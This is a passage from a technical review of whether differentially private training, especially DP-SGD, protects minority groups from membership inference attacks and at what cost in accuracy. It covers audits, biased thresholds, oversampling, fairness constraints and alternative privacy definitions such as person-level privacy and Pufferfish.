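The gap in advantage fell from 0.25 to 0.016 at an epsilon of 5, and the remaining gap may be noise. In each run, the researchers tested the attack on a fifth of the records, or about 100 members and 100 non-members from the smaller group. The accuracy of random guesses about 200 people typically differs from 50% by 3.5 points. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces that to 0.7 points, about the size of the remaining gap in accuracy.

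Noise also explains the one result that seems to show the gap growing under privacy. On Broward, the racial gap in attack accuracy among defendants with one of the two outcomes was 1.2 points without privacy, 1.3 at an epsilon of 5 and 2.0 at an epsilon of 3. The 2.0 is the difference between 50.5% accuracy on one group and 48.5% on the other. The attack did about as well as guessing on the first group and worse than guessing on the second, so this gap has little to do with leakage.

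The ordinary networks in this study overfitted heavily, which accounts for nearly all of the gap on Adult. Among the high earners, the drop in accuracy from training records to new ones was 24.8 points larger for one racial group than for the other, and the gap in the attacker's advantage was 25.0 points. By gender, the two figures were 15.4 and 15.6. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that the figures should match when the attacker can see only whether the model classifies a record correctly, because that attacker's best possible advantage equals the drop in accuracy from training records to new ones. The attacker on Adult could also see the model's confidence scores, but seems to have gained almost nothing from them.

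Private training removed most of the overfitting. On the hospital data, the ordinary network was correct on 91.8% of its training records and 64.9% of new ones. The private network, at an epsilon of 5, was correct on 70.1% and 67.6%, so it was more accurate on new patients. Zhong and colleagues report that two common remedies for overfitting, neither of which guarantees privacy, reduced the gap similarly. Their result is good evidence that private models do not expose minorities through overfitting, but an attack that depends on overfitting cannot show whether the models leak information in subtler ways.

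### False gaps in small groups

Kulynych and colleagues also studied how easily a tester can find a gap that does not exist. If a group has 25 members and 25 non-members, an attack that guesses at random typically shows an advantage of about 0.14 in one direction or the other, compared with 0.02 for a group with 1,000 of each. A tester who attacks one model may therefore find a large gap by chance.

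This kind of error averages out over many models, and a statistical test can show whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. Kulynych and colleagues train 200 models in each setting and measure every group's advantage in each model. They compare groups within the same model, because a model that overfits more than most raises the advantage of all its groups. The standard test is a repeated-measures analysis of variance. If it finds a difference, paired t-tests show which groups differ, with a correction for the number of pairs compared. For two groups, a single paired t-test is enough.

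Training more models does not correct an error in choosing the attack's threshold. In an optimal-threshold attack, the tester tries many thresholds on a group's records and keeps the one that works best on those same records. Suppose 25 members and 25 non-members have losses from exactly the same distribution. The best threshold will still separate them slightly by chance, with an average advantage of about 0.16. With 1,000 of each, the average advantage will be 0.03. The tester would conclude that the small group is much more exposed, and repeating the test would appear to confirm this. Dorseuil and colleagues found the same mistake in audits of epsilon, but it does more harm here because the error grows as the group shrinks.

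To detect such errors, Kulynych and colleagues attack a model that ignores its training data. Nobody can infer membership from such a model, so any advantage is false. The shadow-model attack passed this test, with gaps around zero, and so did an attack that uses a group's average training loss as its threshold. The optimal-threshold attack always found a positive gap, and the gap grew as the smaller group shrank from 1,000 records to 25. In a dataset with four groups, it showed an advantage of 0.04 for the smallest, which had 50 records. (Their version chooses the threshold against the whole population of non-members instead of a small sample, which leaves less room for luck than in the example above.)

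Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues had made a similar mistake in their own 2019 preprint, *Disparate Vulnerability*. They trained private logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 35 random splits of the COMPAS data. The largest gap in attack accuracy between any two racial groups was 29 points without privacy and 12 points at an epsilon of 1. A 12-point gap would mean a gap of 0.24 in advantage, which would be a very serious failure for such a small epsilon.

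The attacker in the preprint sorted people into cells by race, outcome and the model's confidence, counted the members in each cell, and then guessed whether those same people were members. If a cell contains one person, the guess is always right. Judging by the counts for the other groups, two of the racial groups in COMPAS had only about 14 people combined in the held-out data, so many of their cells would have contained one person or none. In the final version, Kulynych and colleagues state that both the method and the preprint's numbers were biased. The 12-point gap is therefore not evidence that private training fails minorities.

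A simple way to avoid the problem is to choose the threshold on some records and measure the attack on others. Yu and colleagues did this for the attacks that performed close to random guessing on every class of their private models, though they noted that stronger attacks exist.

A gap still appears in ordinary models when the attack is unbiased. Kulynych and colleagues generated artificial data with 2,500 records in the larger group and between 100 and 2,500 in the smaller one. Nearly all the gaps were statistically significant. They were largest when the smaller group had 100 records, at no more than about two points of advantage. The models classified almost all new records correctly, so poor accuracy does not explain the gaps.

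### How large a gap the guarantee allows

Kulynych and colleagues conclude that differential privacy bounds the gap but can greatly reduce accuracy. The ceiling on membership advantage applies to each group as well as to the whole dataset, if the group's members and non-members are independent draws from the same population. The best attacker's advantage is at least 0 in every group, because the attacker can always guess at random. The advantages in two groups therefore cannot differ by more than the ceiling.

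This bound limits the gap to 0.46 at an epsilon of 1 and allows almost any gap at an epsilon of 10. The Gaussian formula for DP-SGD that Gomez and colleagues recommend gives tighter limits, about 0.11 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.68 at an epsilon of 10, with delta at 0.00001. Both limits are several times the gaps that unbiased attacks have found in private models, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why the measured gaps are so small.

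### An audit with a threshold for every record

Most of these attacks use one threshold for a whole dataset or a whole group, which can miss a great deal of leakage. Suppose a model's loss on an easy image is 0.01 if the image was in the training data and 0.02 if it was not, while the corresponding losses on a hard image are 1.0 and 2.0. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 always labels the easy image a member and the hard one a non-member, so the advantage is 0 on both. With a threshold of 0.015 for the easy image and 1.5 for the hard one, the attacker is always right.

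*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate threshold for each record. Finding these thresholds normally requires a separate absent-record test for each record, so 600 records at 400 models each would need 240,000 models.

Yang and colleagues instead train models in pairs, flipping a coin for each record to decide which of the two models trains on it. After 200 pairs, every record has been in the training data of exactly 200 models and absent from the other 200, so the same 400 models can be used for every record. On 600 handwritten digits, the results of this method and the full absent-record test differed by less than 0.01 on average, and the differences did not vary significantly from digit to digit.

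The table shows the gap in advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Delta was 0.00001. The Law dataset covers 20,798 American law students.

| Dataset | Groups | No privacy | Epsilon 10 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender, about 2 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Law | Race, about 5 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity, five groups of 1,692 to 10,078 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
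| MNIST | Ten digits, equal numbers | 4.92 | 3.54 | 1.83 |

Private training with an epsilon of 10 removed about a third of the gap on each dataset. With an epsilon of 1, it removed about half on Adult and 86% on UTKFace. Most of these reductions are clearly larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.02 to 0.18 points. Private training barely reduced accuracy on Adult and Law, so lost accuracy alone does not explain the smaller gap on those datasets.

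The MNIST gap is the largest, but it is not a minority gap, because Yang and colleagues took 1,000 examples of each digit. The groups differ in how hard they are to learn, not in size. The simpler models the researchers trained on MNIST had larger gaps than the convolutional network in the table. For logistic regression, the gap was 11.13 points without privacy, 6.16 at an epsilon of 10 and 2.30 at an epsilon of 1. The gaps for the other datasets may not be minority gaps either, because each is the difference between the most and least exposed groups and does not show which group is most exposed.

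Yang and colleagues choose each record's threshold using the same 400 results they then score, a practice Kulynych and colleagues warn against. As a result, even a model that leaked nothing would show an advantage of about 0.06 on every record. But each record has 400 results whatever the size of its group, so this error is about the same in every group and largely cancels out of the gap between groups. The audit therefore overstates each group's exposure, but it measures the gaps more reliably.

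### Why weaker attacks gave the opposite result on MNIST

Yang and colleagues ran two average-case attacks on the same MNIST networks, and neither showed that private training reduced the gap. With one threshold for all digits, the gap rose from 2.45 points without privacy to 2.63 at an epsilon of 10. With one threshold per digit, it rose from 1.248 to 1.254. They conclude that such attacks underestimate the risk to each group and can therefore mismeasure the effect of private training.

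The example with the easy and the hard image shows how this can happen. The success of a shared threshold depends on how much the model leaks and on how many of a digit's losses lie close to the threshold. Private training reduces the leakage but also raises the losses, probably by different amounts for different digits. One digit's losses may move towards the threshold and another's away from it, so the measured gap can grow even though the model leaks less about every digit. This matters much less with a separate threshold for each record.

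The increases are also tiny. A rise of 0.006 points with one threshold per digit is practically no change, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. Even a real increase would not contradict differential privacy, which limits the gap but does not guarantee that it will be smaller than in an ordinary model.

### Private models that do not learn a group

Suleymanov and colleagues attacked private models on a synthetic dataset and several datasets about people. They split each dataset into four groups by outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as race. They trained neural networks with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8 and private random forests, which combine many decision trees, at epsilons of 1, 10 and 50. They averaged results over 20 runs and repeated the experiments with four methods for making classifiers fairer, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups or adding synthetic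 records.

They report the attacks on private models only as ticks, which mean that the attack's accuracy on a group was within 2 points of 50%. Almost every group of real people gets a tick, with or without a fairness method. They also ran their version of the likelihood-ratio attack on the networks at an epsilon of 8, and every group in the COMPAS data and in a dataset of bank customers got a tick in all five conditions. The only failures were in the synthetic data, where the smallest group, with about 50 of the 2,500 records, did not get a tick in three of the five conditions.

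These ticks rule out large gaps but not small ones. An accuracy of 52% is an advantage of 0.04, more than three times the largest gap that Yang and colleagues found between groups of people in private models. The attack was also weaker than the original LiRA because, as Suleymanov and colleagues describe it, it fits one pair of bell curves to a whole group instead of to each record, so it cannot correct for how difficult each record is.

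Some groups got a tick for protection because the private model had learned almost nothing about them, which also meant that it did not work for them. This is one of the two possibilities that the accuracy figures of Truex and colleagues left open. On the bank data, the private forests' accuracy fell by 35 to 40 points for people with the favourable outcome, and in several other settings the private models classified fewer than 5% of a group correctly.

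At epsilons of 3 and 5, Suleymanov and colleagues found what looks like a double disadvantage for one under-represented group in COMPAS. The group failed their test for protection against membership inference, a 52% cut-off on attack accuracy, in nine out of ten conditions, and the model's accuracy on the group still fell by up to 49 points. However, a second COMPAS group failed the test in every condition at an epsilon of 3 and passed it in every condition at 5, although the privacy guarantee is weaker at 5. Attack accuracies that happen to lie close to the cut-off would produce this pattern.

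Two of their three attacks, including the one behind these results, choose the threshold that works best on the records under test. If the threshold can take any value, such an attack would on average score above 52% on a group with fewer than about 450 members and as many non-members, even if the model had leaked nothing. This bias probably explains some of the missing ticks on the Law data. There, both the ordinary and the private networks correctly classified fewer than 5% of the students with the unfavourable outcome, so they evidently predicted the favourable outcome for nearly everyone. A model like that is close to one that ignores its training data, yet the attack still scored above the cut-off on those students. Averaging 20 runs narrows the error bars but doesn't remove the bias. Because the bias makes groups look more exposed than they are, it gives no reason to doubt the ticks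 that groups did get.

Equation 16 in the paper, which defines the optimal-threshold attack for a group, would be a more serious problem if the experiments followed it as printed. It takes members from inside the group and non-members from outside it, so the attack could succeed just by telling one group from another. This is the same mistake as comparing patients of hospital A with patients of hospital B. Equation 9 takes members and non-members from the same group, and so does the pseudocode for one of the other attacks.

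The results suggest that the researchers did not use equation 16 as printed. In the optimal-threshold results for the bank data, the private forests became slightly more accurate on the largest group, older customers with the unfavourable outcome, while their accuracy on older customers with the favourable outcome fell below 5%. The two groups must therefore have very different losses, and an attack that took its non-members from outside the largest group would have separated them easily. The reported attack scored within 2 points of guessing. Equation 16 more likely contains a notation error, and it would affect only one of the three attacks in any case.

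### What the remaining gap means for one person

At an epsilon of 10, the gap on the Law data is 0.59 points, so an attacker who guesses the membership of 1,000 students from each racial group gets about three more right in the more exposed group. On UTKFace, the attacker gets six more right. On the Adult data of Zhong and colleagues, the difference was 125 without privacy and eight at an epsilon of 5. Even in the more exposed group, an attacker who was 50% sure that a high earner's record was in the training data would be only about 52% sure after attacking the model at an epsilon of 5. For a typical member of a minority, this difference hardly matters.

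These figures are averages, though, and Carlini and colleagues' objection to averages applies to each group as well as to a whole dataset. The Law data contain about 3,300 students from the smaller racial group. If this is the more exposed group, each of its members might have an extra advantage of 0.006, which would harm nobody. But the average would be the same if the attacker had an advantage of 0.68, the highest that the Gaussian formula allows at an epsilon of 10, on 29 students and no extra advantage on the others. An attacker who wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members could then correctly flag each of those 29 in up to 14% of training runs. The second case is extreme, but the average gap does not rule it out.

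The evaluation of the DIME attack on image-generating models has the same limitation. The attack performed close to guessing at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10, but the researchers did not break the results down by group. An attacker with an advantage of 0.5 on 20 of the 1,000 training images and none on the others would have an average advantage of only 0.01, so the result cannot show whether private training left a few unusual images exposed.

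The groups in these studies are also fairly large. The smallest racial or ethnic groups that Yang and colleagues audited have more than 1,600 people, and most groups in the other studies have hundreds. But in the class-sum example, the gap was widest for a class with 25 other records, and in models trained without privacy, Hu and colleagues found the most exposed images in classes of 50 or fewer. The evidence from private models on very small groups, such as people with a rare disease or a clinic's few patients from one ethnic group, comes mostly from synthetic data.

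Measuring attack success for each group at a low false positive rate would settle much of this. A single model is not enough if the group is small, since 50 non-members cannot show whether an attacker wrongly flags one person in a thousand. But 400 models trained in pairs, as in the audit by Yang and colleagues, would together give 10,000 cases in which one of the 50 records was absent from the training data. An attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten of them, enough to estimate the rate roughly. The tester would have to set each record's threshold on some of the models and count successes on the others. The result would describe the training procedure rather than any one released model, but the differential privacy guarantee also applies to the procedure.

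## Is the weakness in the definition, the training method or the chosen epsilon?

If minority records are more exposed because trainers choose large epsilons, a smaller epsilon should protect them. If the cause is DP-SGD, another training method should protect them better at the same epsilon. If the cause is the definition of differential privacy, no differentially private procedure can avoid the problem.

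### What a smaller epsilon costs

A smaller epsilon shrinks the minority gap, as the audit by Yang and colleagues showed, but it also makes models less accurate, and small classes usually lose the most accuracy.

A simple case from Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, shows why. A classifier has one input, say a blood-test result, and separates sick people from healthy ones at the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The trainer clips every value to between −R and R and adds Gaussian noise to each average. Replacing one record moves the average of a class with n records by at most 2R/n, so the noise needs a standard deviation of

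(2R / (n · ε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Privacy noise depends on class size and epsilon only through their product, so a class of 200 at an epsilon of 1 gets about as much noise as a class of 9,800 at an epsilon of 0.02. As a class shrinks, ordinary sampling error grows more slowly than this noise, in proportion to 1/√n, so privacy accounts for a growing share of the total error.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found the same pattern in neural networks, and Truex and colleagues found it with automobiles. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of eights in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly. A private one with an epsilon of 6.23 classified 77% of eights and 98% of twos correctly. The difference between the two digits was at least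 20 points at every privacy setting they tried.

They also trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and a classifier that separates positive from negative tweets on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases private training reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group. Size was not the only factor, though, because the private model still recognised reptiles well in a set of wildlife photographs where they were a fairly small class.

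Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained a network to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities, varying epsilon and the share of photographs that showed men, from 30% down to 0.1%. Even at 30%, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 points, both at an epsilon of 16.2 and at 4.98. At 0.1%, or 30 photographs, it widened the gap by 19 points at an epsilon of 16.2 and by 52 points at 4.98.

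At the smallest epsilon, 1.15, the accuracy gap was closer to the ordinary model's than at either of the larger epsilons, except at the most extreme imbalance, but this did not help the men. In the dataset with 10% men, overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy, on a task where guessing scores 50%. As epsilon shrinks, the gap apparently widens while the model can still learn the large group, then narrows once it learns both groups poorly.

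Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of these losses in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. In their model, every example combines a clear feature shared by its whole class with a noisy pattern that varies between examples but has a structure typical of the class. A network can learn the shared feature or memorise the patterns of individual training examples, and atypical examples depend more on the memorised patterns. The theory gives an upper bound on the test error for each way of learning. The noise from private training raises both bounds, but for atypical examples its effect also grows with the square root (28 for a 784-pixel input) of the number of input dimensions. Noise that hardly affects the shared feature can therefore wipe out the memorised patterns.

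The theorems cover only very wide two-layer networks and data with this two-part structure. They also compare upper bounds, and a higher bound does not prove a higher error. Experiments support them, though. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, while private networks with an epsilon of 8 were clearly worse on the atypical ones. The classes in these datasets are about the same size, so the private networks did worse on the atypical images because of what those images look like.

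### Does accuracy on rare cases require memorisation?

Vitaly Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) applies to every training method. He considers a population with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, some of which appear exactly once in the training data. The learner cannot tell whether such an example represents a subpopulation that will turn up again or is merely an oddity or labelling mistake. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes the two cases as statistically indistinguishable during training.

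Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients to recommend one of ten treatments, and 2,000 rare conditions each affect one patient in 10,000. About 740 of these conditions will appear exactly once in the training data, and together they account for 7.4% of future patients. A model that memorises these single records can recommend the right treatment for all those patients, while a model that ignores the records has to guess.

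Feldman's definition of memorisation is close to the absent-record test. A training method memorises a record's label if the model is likely to predict that label when the record is in the training data but unlikely to when it is absent. The difference between the two probabilities is also the advantage of an attacker who only checks whether the model predicts the record's label correctly. Differential privacy limits this advantage, so it limits memorisation too.

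The definition therefore limits the accuracy of any private method. Suppose a model that has seen no example of a condition picks the right treatment 10% of the time. One training example can raise this probability by at most a factor of e^ε, and it can lower the probability of a wrong answer by at most the same factor, which gives a second limit. For k examples, group privacy replaces ε with kε. The table shows the stricter of the two limits, taking delta as zero.

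| Training examples of the condition | Highest accuracy at epsilon 0.1 | At epsilon 1 | At epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 27% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 12% | 74% | Above 99.99% |
| 5 | 16% | 99.4% | Above 99.99% |
| 50 | 99.4% | Above 99.99% | Above 99.99% |

The trade-off is unavoidable when a condition has a single example and epsilon is small. At an epsilon of 1, no private model can be right about more than 27% of the patients with those 740 conditions, so its overall accuracy is at least 5 points lower than that of a model that is right about all of them. But the limit almost disappears with five examples at an epsilon of 1, or with one example at an epsilon of 8.

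So the definition does not explain why a private network with an epsilon of 6.23 recognised only 77% of eights after training on 500 of them. The table gives upper limits, which perhaps no private method can reach. Still, the training method is the likelier cause, because 500 examples is far more than one.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results on single examples apply to more typical datasets. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) goes much further, concluding that individual privacy and group fairness are incompatible, and cites Feldman's theory as part of the evidence. The theory supports this for a person who is the only one of their kind in the data, but not for a group with hundreds of members.

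### Why DP-SGD falls short of the limit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the two steps of DP-SGD, clipping and adding noise, separately. The digit network still recognised 93% of eights with either step alone, but only 77% with both.

A batch of 256 images contains two or three eights on average. The private network keeps misclassifying them, so their gradients stay long. Their average length fell from 170 to 110 over 60 passes through the data, while that of the other digits fell from 23 to 11. Clipping shortens each gradient to a length of 1, so the eights in a batch contribute a combined length of about 3 at most. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each of the network's 431,000 parameters, which gives it a total length of about 525. Clipping without noise leaves the eights' small contribution intact, and without clipping their gradients are long enough to stand out from the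 noise. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but raised epsilon, and longer training did not help.

A model that has already learned general features from public data needs to learn less from the private records. Cummings and colleagues describe language models that lost only a little accuracy when researchers pre-trained them on public text and then fine-tuned them privately. But the gender classifier and the smile detector still showed large gaps, although both started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Cummings and colleagues also warn that public data often represent sensitive applications poorly, so popular benchmarks may overstate the benefit. Public data probably help rare groups least.

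### Clipping some groups harder

Yang and colleagues modified DP-SGD to reduce the privacy gap directly. They had found that a group is more exposed if its average gradient is long compared with the model's whole update. Their method, DP-SGD-S, is meant to give such groups a lower clipping threshold. Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a random batch and computes a gradient for every record, as in DP-SGD.
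2. The trainer shortens any gradient longer than 1, adds up the gradients of each group, adds noise to each sum and divides by the size of the group. The same calculation for the whole batch gives an overall average.
3. For each group, the trainer divides the length of the overall average by the length of the group's average. The result is small for a group that pulls hard on the model.
4. The group's threshold is the standard threshold C times this ratio, up to a cap of 2C.
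5. The trainer clips every gradient at its group's threshold, adds noise in proportion to the highest threshold and updates the model.

Because the noise matches the highest threshold, every record gets at least the stated protection. The group averages in step 2 also leak a little information, so the privacy accounting has to include them. Yang and colleagues keep this leakage small by using about ten times as much noise in step 2 as in step 5.

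The table compares the two methods at an epsilon of 10, with the gaps in percentage points of advantage.

| Dataset | Gap with DP-SGD | Gap with DP-SGD-S | Accuracy with DP-SGD | Accuracy with DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| UTKFace | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |

DP-SGD-S reduced the gap by between 18% and 41%. It lowered accuracy by about two points on the images and by almost nothing on the tabular data. In more than 90% of cases, the groups that were already safer did not become more exposed.

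The group thresholds may not have produced the improvement. If the noise scale in step 2 is 10 and the network has 100,000 parameters, the noise has a length of about 3,200, while the sum of 256 gradients of length 1 has a length of at most 256. The ratio in step 3 then depends almost entirely on group size. As printed, the algorithm divides by the group's size in the whole dataset, so the ratio would probably exceed the cap for most groups. DP-SGD-S would then behave much like ordinary DP-SGD with a higher threshold and more noise, which protects every group better and makes the model less accurate. Yang and colleagues report that raising the cap lowered both the gap and the accuracy, which fits this explanation. Comparing DP-SGD-S with an ordinary DP-SGD model of the same accuracy would show whether the group thresholds add anything.

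### A separate epsilon for each person

Another way to treat records differently is to give each person their own epsilon. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) developed two methods for this in *Have it your way*. Sample puts the records of people with a small epsilon into fewer batches. Scale clips their gradients to a shorter length and adds the same noise for everyone. On CIFAR-10, they gave 34% of the images an epsilon of 1, 43% an epsilon of 2 and the rest an epsilon of 3. Both methods reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 53% when every image had an epsilon of 1.

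In a model where half the records had an epsilon of 10 and half had 20, the likelihood-ratio attack was more successful on the records with the higher epsilon, reaching an AUC of 0.581 compared with 0.537 on the others.

A trainer could use these methods to give exposed groups a smaller epsilon. Boenisch and colleagues assigned the epsilons at random, so their results do not show how this would affect the model's accuracy on a minority. That accuracy would probably fall, because both methods protect a record by letting the model learn less from it. Giving a small class a larger epsilon might improve accuracy on that class, but it would weaken protection for the most exposed records.

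*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling also makes one person's risk depend on the epsilons other people choose. The trainer keeps the average batch size fixed, so if most people choose a small epsilon and appear in fewer batches, everyone else has to appear in more. The trainer adjusts the noise so that each person's epsilon is still correct at the chosen delta, but two procedures with the same epsilon and delta can allow attacks of very different strength. For a person with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of one in a trillion, an attacker's highest possible advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on other people's epsilons.

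Anyone who controls other people's epsilons can exploit this to expose a chosen target without violating any stated guarantee. Kaiser and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded against 62% of their targets. With Scale, other people's choices had about a tenth of the effect and did not change the limit on the attacker's advantage. The weakness therefore lies in Sample and in reporting only one pair of epsilon and delta. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number that limits the extra risk the pair can leave unreported.

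### Copying minority records

Oversampling, a common remedy for class imbalance, copies the records of the small class until the classes are about the same size. It can break the stated privacy guarantee without anyone noticing.

Suppose a person's record is in the training data five times and the trainer runs DP-SGD with an epsilon of 1. The accountant treats each copy as a separate record and reports an epsilon of 1. Without this person, all five copies would be missing, so by group privacy the person's guarantee is an epsilon of 5. Rosenblatt and colleagues state this as a general rule for any private procedure. Their formula also multiplies delta by five, which is too optimistic. The proof of group privacy removes the copies one at a time, which multiplies delta by about 86.

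Balancing the classes by copying records weakens the privacy guarantee only for the smaller class. With 9,800 photographs of light skin and 200 of dark skin, balance requires 49 copies of each photograph of dark skin. The guarantee for patients with dark skin then weakens from an epsilon of 1 to an epsilon of 49, while the guarantee for patients with light skin stays at 1.

The trainer can restore the guarantee by treating the copies as one record, adding up their gradients and clipping the total to C. But a gradient of length C then contributes no more with five copies than with one, so the copies help only records with gradients shorter than C. Giving the small class a larger weight in the loss has the same effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov listed such weights among the techniques that do not combine directly with DP-SGD. Rosenblatt and colleagues later proved that the guarantee holds if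 the trainer applies the weights before clipping. A weight of 5 applied after clipping would raise a record's largest possible contribution to 5C.

Their proof covers only how a weight changes the record's own gradient. If the trainer calculates the weights from the exact class sizes, removing one record also slightly changes the weight of every other record in its class. A careful trainer would calculate the weights from noisy class counts.

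SMOTE, a more elaborate form of oversampling, creates artificial minority records that lie between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. One real record can be a neighbour of many others, so it can influence many artificial records. For a dataset with 25 columns, Rosenblatt and colleagues calculate that an epsilon of 1 can rise to 213 in the worst case. However, *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs real minority records from the artificial ones. The attack works because, in the usual version of SMOTE, each artificial record lies on a straight line between two real ones, and lines that share a real record cross at that record.

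A safer approach is to fit a differentially private statistical model to the data and draw as many artificial minority records from it as needed. Only the fitting uses the real records, so drawing more artificial ones does not raise epsilon. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, this approach performed best on average, while a neural network trained with weighted DP-SGD did poorly. This is some evidence that a different method can improve performance on small classes at the same epsilon.

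### Fairness constraints

Some trainers impose a fairness constraint, such as equal error rates across groups. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that models trained this way leaked significantly more about disadvantaged groups than unconstrained models, and that the increase was larger when the training data were more biased. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that stricter constraints raised the risk further. This is probably because the model can equalise error rates only by fitting the disadvantaged group's records more closely, which membership inference detects.

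Later results, including those of Suleymanov and colleagues, suggest that the effect does not always occur. Kulynych and colleagues proved that fairness constraints can reduce unequal exposure to some limited kinds of attacker. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) reports that fairness methods for binary classifiers tended to make membership inference less successful, because the models became less confident about most of their training records.

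This does not directly contradict Chang and Shokri, since attacks can become weaker on most records and stronger on those of a small group. Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, object to average measures of attack success, as Carlini and colleagues did, so the disagreement may partly be about measurement. Either way, a fairness constraint cannot push leakage above the ceiling if the trainer also uses differential privacy and accounts for the privacy loss correctly.

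### Changing what the definition protects

The definition protects one record at a time, so better training cannot solve the problem of dependent records. Researchers have changed the definition in two ways to deal with it.

Person-level differential privacy treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in one person's records. The trainer samples people instead of records, combines what the model learns from each person into one update, clips that update and adds noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to train a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each. If the guarantee covered single posts with an epsilon of 1, group privacy would give a user with 247 posts an epsilon of 247. The person-level guarantee covers all of a user's posts with one epsilon.

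Epsilon rose above the target of 10 in these experiments. The private model mostly predicted very common words and was less accurate than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words.

Person-level privacy assumes that the trainer knows which records belong to whom. Cummings and colleagues note that one record in a social network can involve several people, and that it is unclear whether the unit of protection in a language model should be a word fragment, a paragraph or everything a user has written. Person-level privacy also covers only a person's own records, not what other people's records, such as a relative's, reveal about them. A trainer could treat a whole hospital as one unit, but a model trained on a single hospital's data would then have to look nearly the same whichever hospital supplied the data, so it could learn almost nothing.

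In Pufferfish, the framework of Kifer and Machanavajjhala, the designer lists pairs of secrets, such as "Ada has the disease" and "Ada does not have the disease". The designer also lists the probability distributions that could have produced the data, including the ways in which records might depend on each other. A procedure M satisfies Pufferfish with parameter ε if

Pr[M(D) = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) = o | s′, θ]

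for every output o, every listed distribution θ and every pair of secrets s and s′ that are both possible under θ. This is the conditioning comparison that Tschantz, Sen and Datta distinguish from intervention. If Ada's disease makes Byron's more likely, the limit covers what both of their records reveal.

In the earlier example of two partly dependent numbers, changing the first can move the sum by 1.5 on average, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1.5/ε satisfies Pufferfish. Ordinary differential privacy requires a scale of 1/ε, so the stronger protection needs only 50% more noise here. With 100 identical records, it would need 100 times as much noise as ordinary differential privacy.

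Pufferfish protects only against the dependence that its designer has foreseen and included in a list of possible data distributions. If the real dependence is stronger than in any listed distribution, the guarantee may not hold. If the list contains every possible distribution, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any useful result.

The epsilons of separate Pufferfish releases also do not always add up to a bound on their combined leakage. Suppose the data are two independent fair coin flips and only the first is secret. Publishing the second flip reveals nothing about the first, and neither does publishing whether the two flips match. Each release satisfies Pufferfish with an epsilon of 0, but together they reveal the secret exactly. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD adds up leakage over thousands of steps, so a trainer cannot switch to Pufferfish and keep the same accountant.

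### Which failures are general

Two of these failures would remain even with a better training method and a better definition. At small epsilons, no private model can be reliably accurate about a person who is the only one of their kind in the data. And if a model is useful because of what it learned about an addiction clinic's patients, that same knowledge can reveal which clinic's patients it learned from.

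Most of the other failures come from current practice. Trainers can count copies correctly, apply class weights before clipping, protect people instead of records, and report more than one pair of epsilon and delta. DP-SGD loses far more accuracy on classes with hundreds of examples than the definition requires, although nobody has shown how much of that accuracy a better method could recover at moderate epsilon.

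Only part of the minority gap in membership inference comes from DP-SGD, where hard records have long gradients. The class-sum example also has a gap, even though every record contributes equally. A trainer can close this second part of the gap only by adding more noise to hide the small class, and the model then learns less about the people in it.
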